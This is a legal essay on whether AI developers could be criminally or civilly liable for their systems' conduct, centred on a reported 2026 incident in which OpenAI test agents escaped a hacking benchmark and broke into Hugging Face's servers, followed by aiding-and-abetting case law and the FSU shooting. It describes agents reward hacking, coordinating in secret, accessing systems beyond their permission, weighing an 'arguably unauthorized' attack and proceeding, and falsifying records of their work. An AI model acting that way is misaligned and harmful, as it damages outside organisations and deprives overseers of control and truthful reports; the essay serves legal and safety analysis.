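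Most developers resemble FedEx in this respect, since they charge the same price whether or not an agent misbehaves, and a deleted database is bad for business. But some gaming may increase sales. An agent that removes failing tests appears to finish more of its work. A developer that knew this and left the fault alone because customers liked the results would be closer to Backpage, and its profit would help show why it took the risk.

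The strongest reason the comparison fails is that a developer has more control than an accomplice. The lookout cannot stop his partner from pulling the trigger, whereas a developer can often limit what its agent can do, retrain it or shut it down. *People v. Knoller*, a California case that Just Security also discusses, concerned a woman who kept two large, aggressive dogs. They had been out of control or threatened people and other dogs in about 30 incidents, and she admitted that she was not strong enough to hold them. She went on walking them through her apartment building without muzzles, and they killed a neighbour. A jury convicted her of second degree murder, but the trial judge ordered a new trial on that charge. The state's Supreme Court held that the charge required her to have been aware that she was endangering someone's life.

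Prosecutors relied on what Knoller knew and what she failed to do, without having to treat her as the dogs' accomplice. They could take the same approach to a developer that ignored repeated warnings about its agent. The case for holding a developer responsible gets stronger the more the developer resembles an owner or a manufacturer, but that resemblance also makes it less like a lookout, whose guilt depends on what someone else decided to do.

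Control may also lie with somebody other than the developer. After a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors found no basis for charging the car company. They charged the backup driver, who had been distracted from the road by a streaming device. A coding agent that works overnight may have nobody supervising it. In that case, the people who could have stopped it are those who decided what it could access, and they may work for the developer, the client or both.

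## Would the tests reach OpenAI for the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI had trained the models, set the task and run the agents on its own computers, so there is little room to argue that another company should have stopped the agents. OpenAI later published a detailed account of what its staff had seen beforehand. Prosecutors seldom have such good evidence of what a defendant foresaw or should have foreseen. They would still struggle to convict OpenAI as an accomplice, because its staff were running a lawful test and had not joined a crime.

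### The break-in

The agents were working on ExploitGym, which tests how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. In each task, an agent attacks a piece of software and has to bring back a hidden piece of data as proof. OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet. For the test, it had turned off some of the safeguards it uses in its public products, to measure the models' full abilities. A research model that OpenAI never planned to release did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol did the rest.

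Some agents got stuck on their tasks, found ways to communicate with each other, left the test environment and attacked other companies' systems. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also gained control of some of OpenAI's systems.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributed the attack mainly to reward hacking. Most of the agents had already found the right answers by cheating. But some had read about ExploitGym online, and they warned the others that the scoring program might also check how an agent had found its answer. Many therefore kept attacking Hugging Face for days after they had the answers. OpenAI's version of the scoring program made no such check, so the break-in did not raise their scores.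 In its written reasoning, one agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized" and possibly risky, but weighed this against the chance that it might lead to a solution.

### What staff knew beforehand

OpenAI's technical report, published on August 26, gives most of the dates.

| Date | What the agents did | What staff saw or did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Exchanged messages and reached the internet without permission | An internal team noticed both |
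| June 27 | Explored the research network | An alert led staff to the agents. Staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| July 5 | Had taken control of a shared service and overloaded it | Staff found the compromise, took the service offline and made repairs |
| July 7 | Returned to the test | Staff had allowed testing to resume |
| July 11–13 | Broke into Hugging Face | Staff did not yet know |
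| July 19–20 | Broke further into OpenAI's own systems | An alert prompted an investigation, which linked the agents to Hugging Face |

Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16, when it did not yet know which model was behind it (Willison, 2026). OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21.

Under a foresight test, a court would ask what somebody at OpenAI actually saw as possible before July 11. Staff had seen agents get onto the internet and take over a service inside the company, but this does not prove that anyone thought the agents might attack another company. Knowledge of the warnings was also divided among different staff. An internal team noticed the agents' messages in May, and the staff who answered the June alert noticed them again, but OpenAI wrote that the leaders handling the July 5 incident did not know about the agents' message board or grasp its significance.

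Prosecutors could try to add these pieces together, as the trial judge allowed in *United States v. Bank of New England*, and then to show the "flagrant organizational indifference" she described to the jury. The June decision to let the test continue helps them. The July response helps the defence, because staff shut the service down, closed the weaknesses they had found and told the supplier about a flaw in its software. But they had the agents back at work within two days.

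Other evidence might show that OpenAI knew more. In a letter to OpenAI dated September 9, Senator Blumenthal (2026) cited researchers who had found nearly 20,000 posts by the agents on an abandoned German website. The researchers suggested that OpenAI knew about the posts by June and cut off the agents' access. If so, staff knew a month before the break-in that their agents were misusing a stranger's computers. Blumenthal also cited an OpenAI staffer, quoted in *Time*, who said that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside the company.

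OpenAI reports that in May, agents in unrelated training and research runs used other people's Hugging Face accounts. If staff knew this at the time, they had warning of a risk to Hugging Face specifically. If they learned it only while investigating in July and August, it is not evidence that they foresaw the break-in.

A foreseeability test depends on what a reasonable developer would have known, regardless of who read which alert. By mid-2026, a reasonable developer would have known that agents cheat. OpenAI illustrated the history of the problem with a boat-racing agent that circled for points instead of finishing its race. Krakovna and colleagues had imagined in 2020 that a system meant to improve traffic flow might break into a city's computers. This general knowledge is still considerably less specific than a prediction that agents would attack an outside company during a test.

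The test's design was a more specific warning. No OpenAI model had produced a correct answer to 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages during the incident. Zhong and colleagues had already shown in 2025 that GPT-5 cheated far less on impossible programming tasks when it could stop and ask a human for help. A developer that gives persistent agents tasks they may be unable to solve, with no easy way to give up, should expect some of the agents to look for another way to pass.

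OpenAI could hardly argue that the hacking skill itself was unforeseeable. The title of the May 11 paper that introduced ExploitGym asked whether AI agents could turn security flaws into "real attacks". OpenAI was running the test to find out how good its models were at this.

### What surprised an investigator

OpenAI asked two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, later listed five things she had been very wrong about at first. She had expected a few agents to have escaped separately, but the team found that about 1,200 agents had been communicating and that 700 of them had worked together on the attack. She had thought reports of agents leaving notes for each other might be garbled, but the main message board held more than 70,000 messages and files from less than a week. She had also assumed the agents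 were trying to get the answers to their tasks, when most of those that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about the scoring program. Agents sometimes risked failing their own tasks to help the group, and some tried to falsify the records of what they had done.

This would help defence lawyers, who could argue that if a specialist got so much wrong even after OpenAI had announced the break-in, a reasonable developer would not have predicted it in advance. Cotra also described a typical publicly known case of reward hacking from six months before, in which a single agent edited a test or opened an answer file that it was not supposed to see. The jump from that to a joint attack on another company is bigger than the jump from a wooden post to a knife, which was enough to overturn the murder conviction in *R v English*.

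But most of her surprises concern how the agents carried out the attack and why. She already knew that agents had broken into Hugging Face. Staff also had information she lacked, since they had seen agents exchanging messages in May. The compromise they found on July 5 resembled the later break-in much more closely than an edited test file does.

The result therefore depends on how a court describes what had to be foreseen. If the description is only that agents would leave the test environment, staff had already seen that happen. If it is that 700 agents would attack Hugging Face to learn about a check that their own test did not include, nobody would have predicted it. Courts that ask about the type of crime, as in *R v Bainbridge*, would use a description between these, such as "agents gain unauthorised access to another organisation's computers". A reasonable developer should have foreseen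 that by July 7, because agents built to exploit security flaws had just taken over a service inside OpenAI, and there was little reason to think they would treat outsiders' computers differently if they got out again. It is much less certain that anyone at OpenAI actually foresaw it.

### The tests applied

The table applies the four complicity tests on the assumption that a court accepts that an AI agent can be a principal and treats the break-in as the agents' crime. It also includes the federal hacking law, under which prosecutors could charge OpenAI directly.

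| Test | What prosecutors would have to prove | Would it reach OpenAI? |
|---|---|---|
| Natural and probable consequences | OpenAI meant to help with a target crime, and the break-in was a foreseeable result of that crime | No. The break-in was probably foreseeable by July 7, but the test was lawful, so there was no target crime |
| *Pinkerton* | OpenAI had joined a conspiracy, and the break-in was a foreseeable act in furtherance of it | No. OpenAI had not agreed with anyone to commit a crime |
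| *Jogee* | OpenAI intended to assist or encourage the break-in | No. Staff had tried to keep the agents in, and any foresight would only be evidence of intent |
| Model Penal Code 2.06(4) | OpenAI meant to promote the conduct that caused a prohibited result, and was at least as careless about the result as the offence requires | Probably not. Hacking offences mostly punish the access itself, and OpenAI wanted attacks only on the test software |
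| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | OpenAI intentionally accessed Hugging Face's computers, knowing the facts that made the access unauthorised | Not on the public evidence. Staff learned of the access a week after it ended |

There is no target crime here either, although OpenAI asked for something that looks like one. It told its agents to break into things, whereas the developer in the traffic example wanted only shorter journeys. But OpenAI gave its agents software that they were free to attack, and Hugging Face's servers were not part of it. Similarly, a locksmith who teaches a class to open practice locks has not encouraged a burglary if his students go next door and pick the lock of a shop. He taught them the method and encouraged them to use it, but he gave them permission to open only the practice locks.

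If the locksmith catches students forcing doors inside the school and holds another class two days later, he is careless, or perhaps reckless. Prosecutors might point to that change in his position, but it does not make him a party to the burglary. The old English foresight rule, which Australia and Hong Kong kept, would not help prosecutors either, because it also requires a shared criminal plan.

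Under *Pinkerton*, the agents looked much more like conspirators with each other than with OpenAI, because they shared tools, divided up the work and pursued a common aim. Even if a court were willing to call 700 copies of a program conspirators, OpenAI was not a member of the group. The agents were working against its instructions and also attacking its network.

Section 2.06(4) would help prosecutors more if the attack had killed someone, for example by disabling a hospital's computers. The case would then resemble *State v. McVay*, with the decision to resume testing corresponding to the decision to run the steamer. But OpenAI's staff made repairs before resuming testing, and prosecutors would have to prove that the staff knew the repairs might not be enough.

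### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

Federal prosecutors would more likely ignore complicity and ask whether OpenAI had committed the crime itself. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 is the main federal law against hacking. Its central offences punish people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation or go beyond the access they have. In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) told their law firm's clients in early August that the incident raised the question of whether a company could be liable when the intruder was its AI agent.

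The Act punishes intentional access. According to Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, the U.S. Justice Department says its lawyers must prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. OpenAI says its staff first connected its agents with the Hugging Face attack on July 20. The agents had finished breaking in on July 13.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, came closest to arguing that the facts amount to a crime. He told a Senate hearing on September 30 that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published reports on the incident would make them "read like a criminal indictment" that included a confession.

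He is right about how the reports would read. An employee who wrote that an attack was "arguably unauthorized" and took part in it anyway would have supplied the evidence the Justice Department asks for. But rewording the reports to describe a human adds a human mind that was not there, and does not show that anyone at OpenAI intended the attack.

Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, took the opposite view in Tucker (2026), *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*. He thought it would be "a pretty big stretch" to say that the companies intended the attacks. He expected prosecutors to find it hard to attribute an agent's intention to its developer, even if an agent can act intentionally. Leonard Bailey, who once led the cybersecurity unit in the department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he would not consider a charge under the Act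 as it stands. He also doubted that amending it would necessarily help, because such laws are supposed to apply the same way to any technology.

Michael Zweiback, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor in Los Angeles, was more open to a prosecution. He told Tucker that the department has statutes it could use against a company that was "reckless in the way that it tests its AI agents". If an agent got loose and did substantial damage, prosecutors would have to decide whether to make an example of the company.

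Recklessness fits the decision to resume testing on July 7 better than intent does. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes people who recklessly damage a computer, but only if they accessed it intentionally and without authorisation. That element is missing here, and the broader federal rule on wilfully causing an offence would not supply it.

A federal court in California did not face this difficulty in March 2026, when it barred Perplexity, an AI company, from using its browser agent to help Amazon's customers shop (Wu, 2026). Perplexity had built the agent to visit shopping sites for its users, so it could hardly deny that it intended the access. The Act works reasonably well when a company wants the access and disputes only whether it had permission. In cases of emergent behaviour, permission is usually clearly lacking, but the company did not want the access.

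FBI director Kash Patel proposed a stricter limit than any of these lawyers did. He told senators in September that the bureau should go after people who create models "with the intention to commit a criminal act", but should not punish someone who made a model lawfully if a criminal later altered and spread it. No criminal took OpenAI's model, so that example does not cover the Hugging Face attack. But if the FBI investigates only developers who intend a crime, it will rarely investigate specification gaming.

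Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, compared the situation to that of a tiger owner who leaves the cage unlocked. The owner did not want the tiger to hurt anyone but knew that it could, and so is responsible for not locking the cage. Nelson was not sure that AI models are as dangerous as a tiger, but his example still illustrates OpenAI's most likely fault, which is keeping something dangerous in a place that had already failed to hold it. That would put the company in much the same position as the dog owner in *People v. Knoller*.

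### When it has happened before

Other organisations soon disclosed similar incidents. On July 30, Anthropic said that its models had accessed three organisations' systems without authorisation during security tests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published a report on an incident of its own on August 4. Meta said that a "misconfiguration" during testing had let a model reach the internet and hack another company, and Google made a similar disclosure in September. By the end of that month, OpenAI had also reported that its models had accessed Australian government systems without permission. Johnson wrote that such incidents had gone from unprecedented to "seemingly routine" within weeks.

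Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who specialises in AI governance, argued that only the first company to suffer such an incident could say it did not know its models might behave this way. After a second, third or fourth incident, Kajunju argued, another one is "at a minimum knowing".

The argument cannot be used against OpenAI for the July break-in, because the other companies disclosed their incidents afterwards. For the next break-in, it makes foreseeability fairly easy to prove. When OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, it called the attack "unprecedented" but expected such incidents to become "more commonplace", so it cannot easily tell a court that a second attack was unforeseeable. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* reports that more frequent incidents could similarly make it easier to argue in civil cases that a company should have expected one.

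The law firm Lowenstein warned its clients against treating the incidents as one pattern. It thought the cases at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK institute had materially different causes, and that companies that confused them would fix the wrong problems. The distinction matters to an engineer, who has to know which control failed, but it helps a defendant less, because a court would probably describe all three cases as agents breaking into real systems during a security test. The cause is part of the manner of the harm, like the rat in *United Novelty Co. v. Daniels*.

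Kajunju's word "knowing" is too strong for what the incidents can prove. A company may know that its agents sometimes escape without knowing that the agents in today's test will do so, or whom they will attack. California's attorney general says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The significance of that figure depends on the number of test runs. If there were 800, about one run in ten went wrong, and anyone starting another would have to take the danger seriously. If there were eight million, the rate was about one in 100,000. Another escape would still be almost certain over the next eight million runs, but that is only statistical knowledge. A court would also need to know how many of the incidents happened before July 7 and how many involved another organisation's computers.

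Repetition makes recklessness easier to prove. After July, any developer that runs a similar test knows about the risk, so prosecutors would mainly have to show that the risk was substantial and that the developer had no good reason to take it. Developers need to test a model's hacking skills to decide which safeguards a public version requires. That need may justify some risk in a well-sealed environment, but it does little to justify using an environment that agents have recently escaped from.

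### Lawsuits and inquiries

Tucker reported that, by late September, the FBI had not announced a criminal investigation into any of the incidents. Attorney General Todd Blanche had said only that the Justice Department would investigate anyone associated with AI who broke the criminal law. The cases that have reached court are civil, and a company can lose them without a jury finding that it was complicit in a crime.

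Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on September 29 under California's computer crime law, which also allows civil claims. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the complaint accuses the company of knowingly accessing Hugging Face's systems without permission or causing others to access them. According to Liu's *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (2026), LASST wants a court order to stop OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, and is not asking for damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

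LASST also cites a California law, in force since January 2026, that bars the developer or user of an AI system from arguing in its defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. The court therefore does not have to find a human principal or decide whether the agents were independent actors, which was one of the problems that complicity law could not solve. The law does not establish that OpenAI acted knowingly, so LASST alleges that the company knew before the attack that its agents were out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. The court may have to decide how specific that knowledge must be, because OpenAI's staff knew that agents were getting onto the internet but may not have known that any agent was heading for Hugging Face.

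California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed the state's own suit on November 16. He accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and of breaking the state's law against unfair and unlawful business practices, and he wants civil penalties and changes to how the company operates. Bonta called the attack the "predictable result" of a culture that puts growth and speed ahead of safety, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026). He is arguing from foreseeability without claiming that OpenAI was an accomplice. The company replied that the state had singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. This may help OpenAI show that it was no more careless than its competitors, but the company also concedes that the problem is widely known.

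The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation, alleging that the company answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The record of what staff knew comes largely from OpenAI, so internal documents could change the assessment of both foresight and recklessness.

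Other states are seeking such documents. Fifteen state attorneys general told OpenAI in early August to preserve its records of the incident (Stan 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). Alabama sent a subpoena later that month. Delaware's Department of Justice, which had approved OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company a year earlier, has also served a subpoena (Baker 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*).

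Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry in September and called OpenAI "reckless" for continuing its tests. He chaired the hearing at which Ohm spoke, and said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined an invitation to testify. Hawley suggested the rule "if you break it, you pay for it" for AI companies. Johnson (2026) reported in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* that House Democrats signalled in early December that they would investigate AI companies and seek new rules, while Republicans complained that the government was not enforcing existing laws.

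## What if a human user commits the crime and the AI system helped?

When a person uses a chatbot to plan a crime and then carries it out, complicity law has a principal to start from, which it lacked in the Hugging Face break-in because no human committed it. A man who shoots people can be tried for murder, and a court can then ask in the ordinary way who helped him.

In such a case, nobody planned the AI system's help. A developer trains a chatbot to give useful answers, and some of those answers help a user commit murder. The developer did not want to assist the killing and may not know that its product did. American courts have mostly dealt with such suppliers in civil cases, where victims sue a company for aiding and abetting somebody else's wrong. The civil rules grew out of the criminal ones. Since 2023, the U.S. Supreme Court has decided three important cases about such suppliers,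 and the supplier won each one.

### The burglar's bookkeeper

The leading civil case, *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983), resembles the lookout's. Bernard Welch, a serial burglar, killed Michael Halberstam while breaking into his home. Halberstam's estate sued Welch's live-in partner, Linda Hamilton, although she was not there and nobody alleged that she knew about the killing.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023) retells the story of Welch and Hamilton, a couple who went from modest circumstances to a substantial fortune in five years together, although Welch had no job. He went out most evenings and came back with antiques, jewellery and precious metals, some of which he melted into ingots in the garage. Hamilton did the bookkeeping. Buyers made out their cheques to her, she falsified her tax returns as Welch directed, and she recorded income but never any payments to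 suppliers.

The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held Hamilton liable for the death. It drew three requirements from earlier cases:

1. The person she helped committed a wrong that caused an injury.
2. When she helped, she was generally aware of her role in an illegal or wrongful activity.
3. She knowingly and substantially assisted the main wrong.

The court added that someone who helps with one wrong may be liable for other reasonably foreseeable acts connected with it. Hamilton knew that Welch was committing some kind of property crime, and violence was a foreseeable risk of that. The court's reasoning is the civil form of the natural and probable consequences rule. The rule is easier to defend here than in *People v. Luparello*, because Hamilton had to pay damages but was not convicted of murder.

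But the court considered foreseeability only after finding that Hamilton had knowingly helped a thief profit from his thefts. If she had kept the books for an antique dealer she had no reason to suspect, the risk of a burglar killing someone would not have mattered. A developer whose chatbot helps a criminal is normally more like that innocent bookkeeper.

### What "knowing and substantial assistance" requires

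On New Year's morning in 2017, a gunman acting for ISIS killed 39 people at the Reina nightclub in Istanbul. The family of one victim, Nawras Alassaf, sued Facebook, Google and Twitter under a 2016 federal statute. It lets victims of terrorism claim damages from anyone who aids and abets an attack "by knowingly providing substantial assistance". Congress wrote in the statute that *Halberstam* provided the proper framework for such claims.

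The family alleged that the companies had known for years that ISIS used their services to recruit and raise money. They also alleged that the companies' recommendation algorithms showed ISIS material to the users most likely to be interested in it, and that their staff removed too little of it. The Supreme Court unanimously held that this was not enough. It accepted that ISIS had committed a wrong and that the companies knew they were playing some role in its activities, but held that the family's case failed on the third requirement.

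The Supreme Court explained that courts should consider "knowing" and "substantial" together. Plaintiffs need stronger evidence that the defendant meant to take part if the help was slight, but a court can more readily infer that intent if the help was direct and extraordinary. In either case, the defendant must have consciously and culpably taken part in the wrong to help it succeed. Shouting "Kill him!" to an attacker can be substantial assistance, but silently watching an assault probably isn't.

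The court in *Halberstam* listed six factors for judging how substantial the help was: the nature of the act, the amount of help, whether the defendant was present, the defendant's relationship to the wrongdoer, the defendant's state of mind, and how long the help lasted. The Supreme Court told judges not to treat these as a checklist. All six bear on whether the defendant culpably joined in.

The social media companies had given ISIS the same service as billions of other people. Their algorithms matched any kind of content with anyone likely to want it, and the family did not allege that the gunman had used the platforms to plan the attack. The family mainly complained that the companies had failed to act, but could not point to a duty to remove users like ISIS. The judges worried that a ruling for the family would make any phone or email company liable merely for knowing about its customers'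 wrongs and not stopping them. A separate claim, that Google had approved some ISIS videos for advertising and shared the revenue, failed because the family gave no details of the amounts or the videos.

After the ruling, a person who helps with an intended wrong is still liable for other wrongs that were a foreseeable risk of it, and he need not know every detail of the plan. The Court also accepted that a person can help a criminal enterprise so systematically that he aids everything it does, and it counted Hamilton as such a person. A commentary in Lawfare, a website on law and national security, argued that the Court had effectively rewritten the statute by creating a new standard when Congress had already chosen one. The Court had justified its approach by saying that the judges in *Halberstam* expected later courts to adapt their framework to new facts.

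It is harder to say that a chatbot's developer merely stood by than it was to say so of Twitter, because Twitter carried words that ISIS had written, while a chatbot composes its own answer to a user's question. But the social media companies knew that ISIS was using their platforms, and a developer's staff may never have heard of the user. Very direct help can make up for weak evidence of a defendant's state of mind, but the Court in Twitter v. Taamneh did not suggest that it could make up for having no knowledge at all.

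### Selling to everyone on the same terms

In *Smith & Wesson Brands v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), the Mexican government sued seven American gun manufacturers for aiding and abetting dealers who sold guns illegally to traffickers. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the suit. Justice Kagan's opinion, reproduced at length in The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025), explains the limits on a supplier's liability more fully than *Taamneh* did.

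Aiding and abetting usually concerns specific wrongful acts, and a plaintiff who alleges help with a whole category of crime must show that the help was "pervasive, systemic, and culpable". Failing to act is rarely enough for liability unless the defendant had a separate duty to act. Routine business that sometimes helps a criminal is not enough either. A merchant who sells to the public is not responsible for his customers' crimes just because he can predict that a few will misuse what they buy.

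That last point defeats most arguments based on statistical knowledge. The developer of a popular chatbot can be certain that some users will ask it for help with crimes, but the gun makers had similar knowledge. Kagan had little doubt that some dealers were selling to traffickers and that the manufacturers knew it.

She contrasted them with the pharmacy in *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943), which sold morphine by mail to a small-town doctor, John Tate. An average doctor needed no more than 400 quarter-grain tablets a year. Tate was buying 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month, at least 300 times as much morphine. The pharmacy gave him special discounts on his largest orders and used high-pressure sales methods, although the Bureau of Narcotics had warned it that lawbreaking doctors were buying from it. The Supreme Court held that the pharmacy could be convicted.

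Mexico had alleged nothing like this. The manufacturers sold to distributors, who sold to dealers, and Mexico neither named the rogue dealers nor showed that the manufacturers knew which ones they were. By Mexico's own account, the manufacturers treated rogue dealers the same as honest ones. They could have done more to find the rogue dealers and cut them off, just as the social media companies could have done more about ISIS, but in neither case did that failure amount to aiding and abetting.

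An AI developer could still be in the pharmacy's position. Suppose its staff notice that one account has been writing ransom demands for months, and the sales team offers the customer a bulk discount and a higher usage limit. The developer has singled out a criminal customer and encouraged his business. If one of his victims then dies because a hospital's computers are locked, the developer could also be liable for the death under the reasoning in *Halberstam*.

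Mexico also faced a federal statute that shields gun makers from most suits over crimes committed with their guns, including ordinary negligence claims. It therefore needed to prove aiding and abetting. That statute does not apply to the victims of a crime planned with a chatbot, so losing on aiding and abetting would not end their case.

### Knowing which customer

Cox Communications, an internet provider with about six million subscribers, had far more specific information than the manufacturers, who did not know which dealers were breaking the law. Over roughly two years, a firm working for Sony and other music companies sent Cox 163,148 notices that somebody had used a particular connection to copy music illegally. Cox sent warnings and suspended accounts, but permanently cut off only 32 subscribers for copying, compared with hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded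 the music companies $1 billion.

The Supreme Court overturned the verdict in March 2026 in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*, which FindLaw reproduces. Seven justices held that a provider is liable for its users' copying only if it intended them to use the service for copying. Copyright owners can prove this intent only by showing either that the provider actively encouraged the copying or that it tailored the service to copying, so that the service has no substantial lawful use. A provider is not liable merely because it continues to serve customers it knows are infringing.

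In *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, the law professor Tyler Ochoa (2026) observes that the majority seemingly rejected the "knowledge plus material contribution" test, which appeals courts had used for more than 50 years. A developer that knew about a user's plan and whose chatbot helped with it would have met that test easily.

Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority's rule too narrow. She would have kept ordinary aiding-and-abetting liability, under which a court can sometimes infer intention from knowledge. Her example was a person who hands someone a gun, certain that the recipient will shoot somebody. A court could find that the supplier intentionally aided the shooting, even if the supplier did not want anyone to get shot.

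In Sotomayor's view, Cox was not liable because it knew which connection had been used for copying but not who had done it. A home connection may serve a whole family and perhaps a neighbour who has the Wi-Fi password. Some of Cox's customers were regional internet companies with thousands of users of their own.

A chatbot developer would find it harder than Cox did to argue that it could not tell who was using its service, because an account often belongs to one person and the company's computers process the whole conversation. If an employee reads a conversation in which a user says he will shoot people tomorrow, and lets the chatbot keep advising him, the company's position is very close to that of the person who hands over the gun. Under the majority's rule, the company might still escape liability because it neither promoted the chatbot for murder nor designed it solely for unlawful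 use.

Courts are unlikely to extend the majority's rule that far. *Cox* was a copyright case that involved no deaths. The Court did not overrule *Taamneh*, which allows judges to infer participation from very direct help. All three decisions interpreted federal statutes, so none binds a state court deciding a negligence claim or murder charge under state law.

### The shooting at Florida State University

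In April 2025 a student at Florida State University in Tallahassee shot and killed two people on campus and injured others. Sheppard (2026), in *Who's guilty when AI helps kill?*, recounts some of the gunman's questions to ChatGPT. Earlier that day, he had asked how the country would react to a shooting at his school and when the student union was busiest. He had also asked how to use his gun and what ammunition to use.

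Florida's attorney general opened a criminal investigation. Sheppard, who teaches criminal law and works on defence cases, wrote in May 2026 that the attorney general was considering charges against OpenAI or the people who developed ChatGPT. The state also filed a civil suit against the company in June, and eight other states sued in October, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026).

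OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss several private suits over the FSU shooting. One plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT encouraged it. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports OpenAI's response that it could not have known the shooter's plans and had no duty to give a warning that might have stopped him. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that, in response to three other suits, OpenAI argued that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product, let alone a defective one.

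The six *Halberstam* factors give a mixed picture of OpenAI's position as an alleged aider and abettor:

| Factor | Hamilton and the burglar | OpenAI and the shooter |
|---|---|---|
| Nature of the act | Burglary for profit, which requires a way to sell stolen goods | A mass shooting, which requires a weapon and a crowd |
| Amount of help | Handled the money for the whole business | Answers about the campus, the gun and the ammunition |
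| Presence | Absent when Welch killed | No staff present, though the shooter asked some questions the same day |
| Relationship | Lived with him and shared his wealth | Provided him with a service open to the public |
| State of mind | Knew he was stealing and helped him profit | Says it could not have known his plan |
| Duration | Years | At least part of one day |

The AI system's help was more specific than anything Twitter gave the gunman in Istanbul. The relationship and state-of-mind factors favour OpenAI. After *Taamneh*, these factors matter most because they show whether a defendant joined in the wrongdoing.

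The claim that a company could not have known about a user's crime is stronger than the claim that it did not know. Prosecutors would find it hard to prove that the company foresaw the crime. The conversation passed through the company's computers, but that does not mean any employee read it, and a court cannot treat text on a server as a person's knowledge. Even under the collective knowledge rule from *United States v. Bank of New England*, prosecutors have to start with facts that some employee knew.

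Foreseeability would depend on what a reasonable developer could have found out. Many people want to know when a student union is busy. A question about the reaction to a shooting at the user's own school is more alarming, especially alongside questions about a gun and its ammunition. A program that reviewed all these questions together might well have flagged them.

Some invented figures show how much the company could have learned from such an alarm. Suppose a chatbot has a billion users, ten of whom are planning a mass shooting. A monitoring program catches all ten and wrongly flags one in every 100,000 of the others, perhaps because they are writing novels or are worried about school safety. Over a year, it would flag about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one alarm in a thousand would be correct. No single alarm would give the company anything like the certainty in Sotomayor's gun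 example. But 10,000 alarms a year is fewer than 30 a day, which a large company could afford to have people check. A developer that chose not to check them might be negligent without being an accomplice.

Sheppard reaches a similar result in criminal law. She thinks ChatGPT's answers would make it an accomplice to murder if it were a person, but software has no desire for a crime to succeed. Prosecutors would have to pursue the people behind it, who could rely on *People v. Lauria* (1967), a California case about a telephone answering service. Lauria admitted knowing that some of his customers were prostitutes and said he tolerated them as long as they paid their bills. He did not favour them or charge them more. The appeal court held that he was not guilty, because he neither intended to further prostitution nor had a stake in it. Sheppard expects developers to have the same defence, "no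 matter how foreseeable occasional tragedies may be".

She is probably right about the result, but *Lauria* is a weaker precedent for a murder case than she suggests. It concerned prostitution, a minor offence, and the judges said that knowledge alone might be enough to convict someone who kept providing an answering service for a serious crime such as collecting ransom. The California decision would not bind a Florida court in any case. OpenAI's better defence is that, unlike Lauria, it did not know what its customer was doing. The requirement of advance knowledge in *Rosemond v. United States* would support the same defence in a federal case.

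Sheppard wants the law to go further. She suggests prosecuting the "functional equivalent" of a guilty mind when a chatbot has full knowledge of a highly foreseeable crime and gives answers that clearly help with it, though she leaves open whom to punish. Like Hallevy's direct liability, this would convict a company without proof that anyone in it knew about the crime or wanted it. It also depends on courts being able to tell when a chatbot "knows", which is hardest when each question looks innocent on its own.

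The help that OpenAI calls factual information was not emergent behaviour in the usual sense, because the user asked for it and the company built ChatGPT to answer questions. Encouragement could be emergent, because if a chatbot urges a hesitant user to go through with a shooting, nobody designed it to do so and the user may not have asked for it. Encouraging a crime, for example by shouting "Kill him!", is also a traditional way of becoming an accomplice, and OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT provided factual information does not rebut a claim of encouragement. The full record of the conversation will therefore matter a good deal to the plaintiff who alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the attack.

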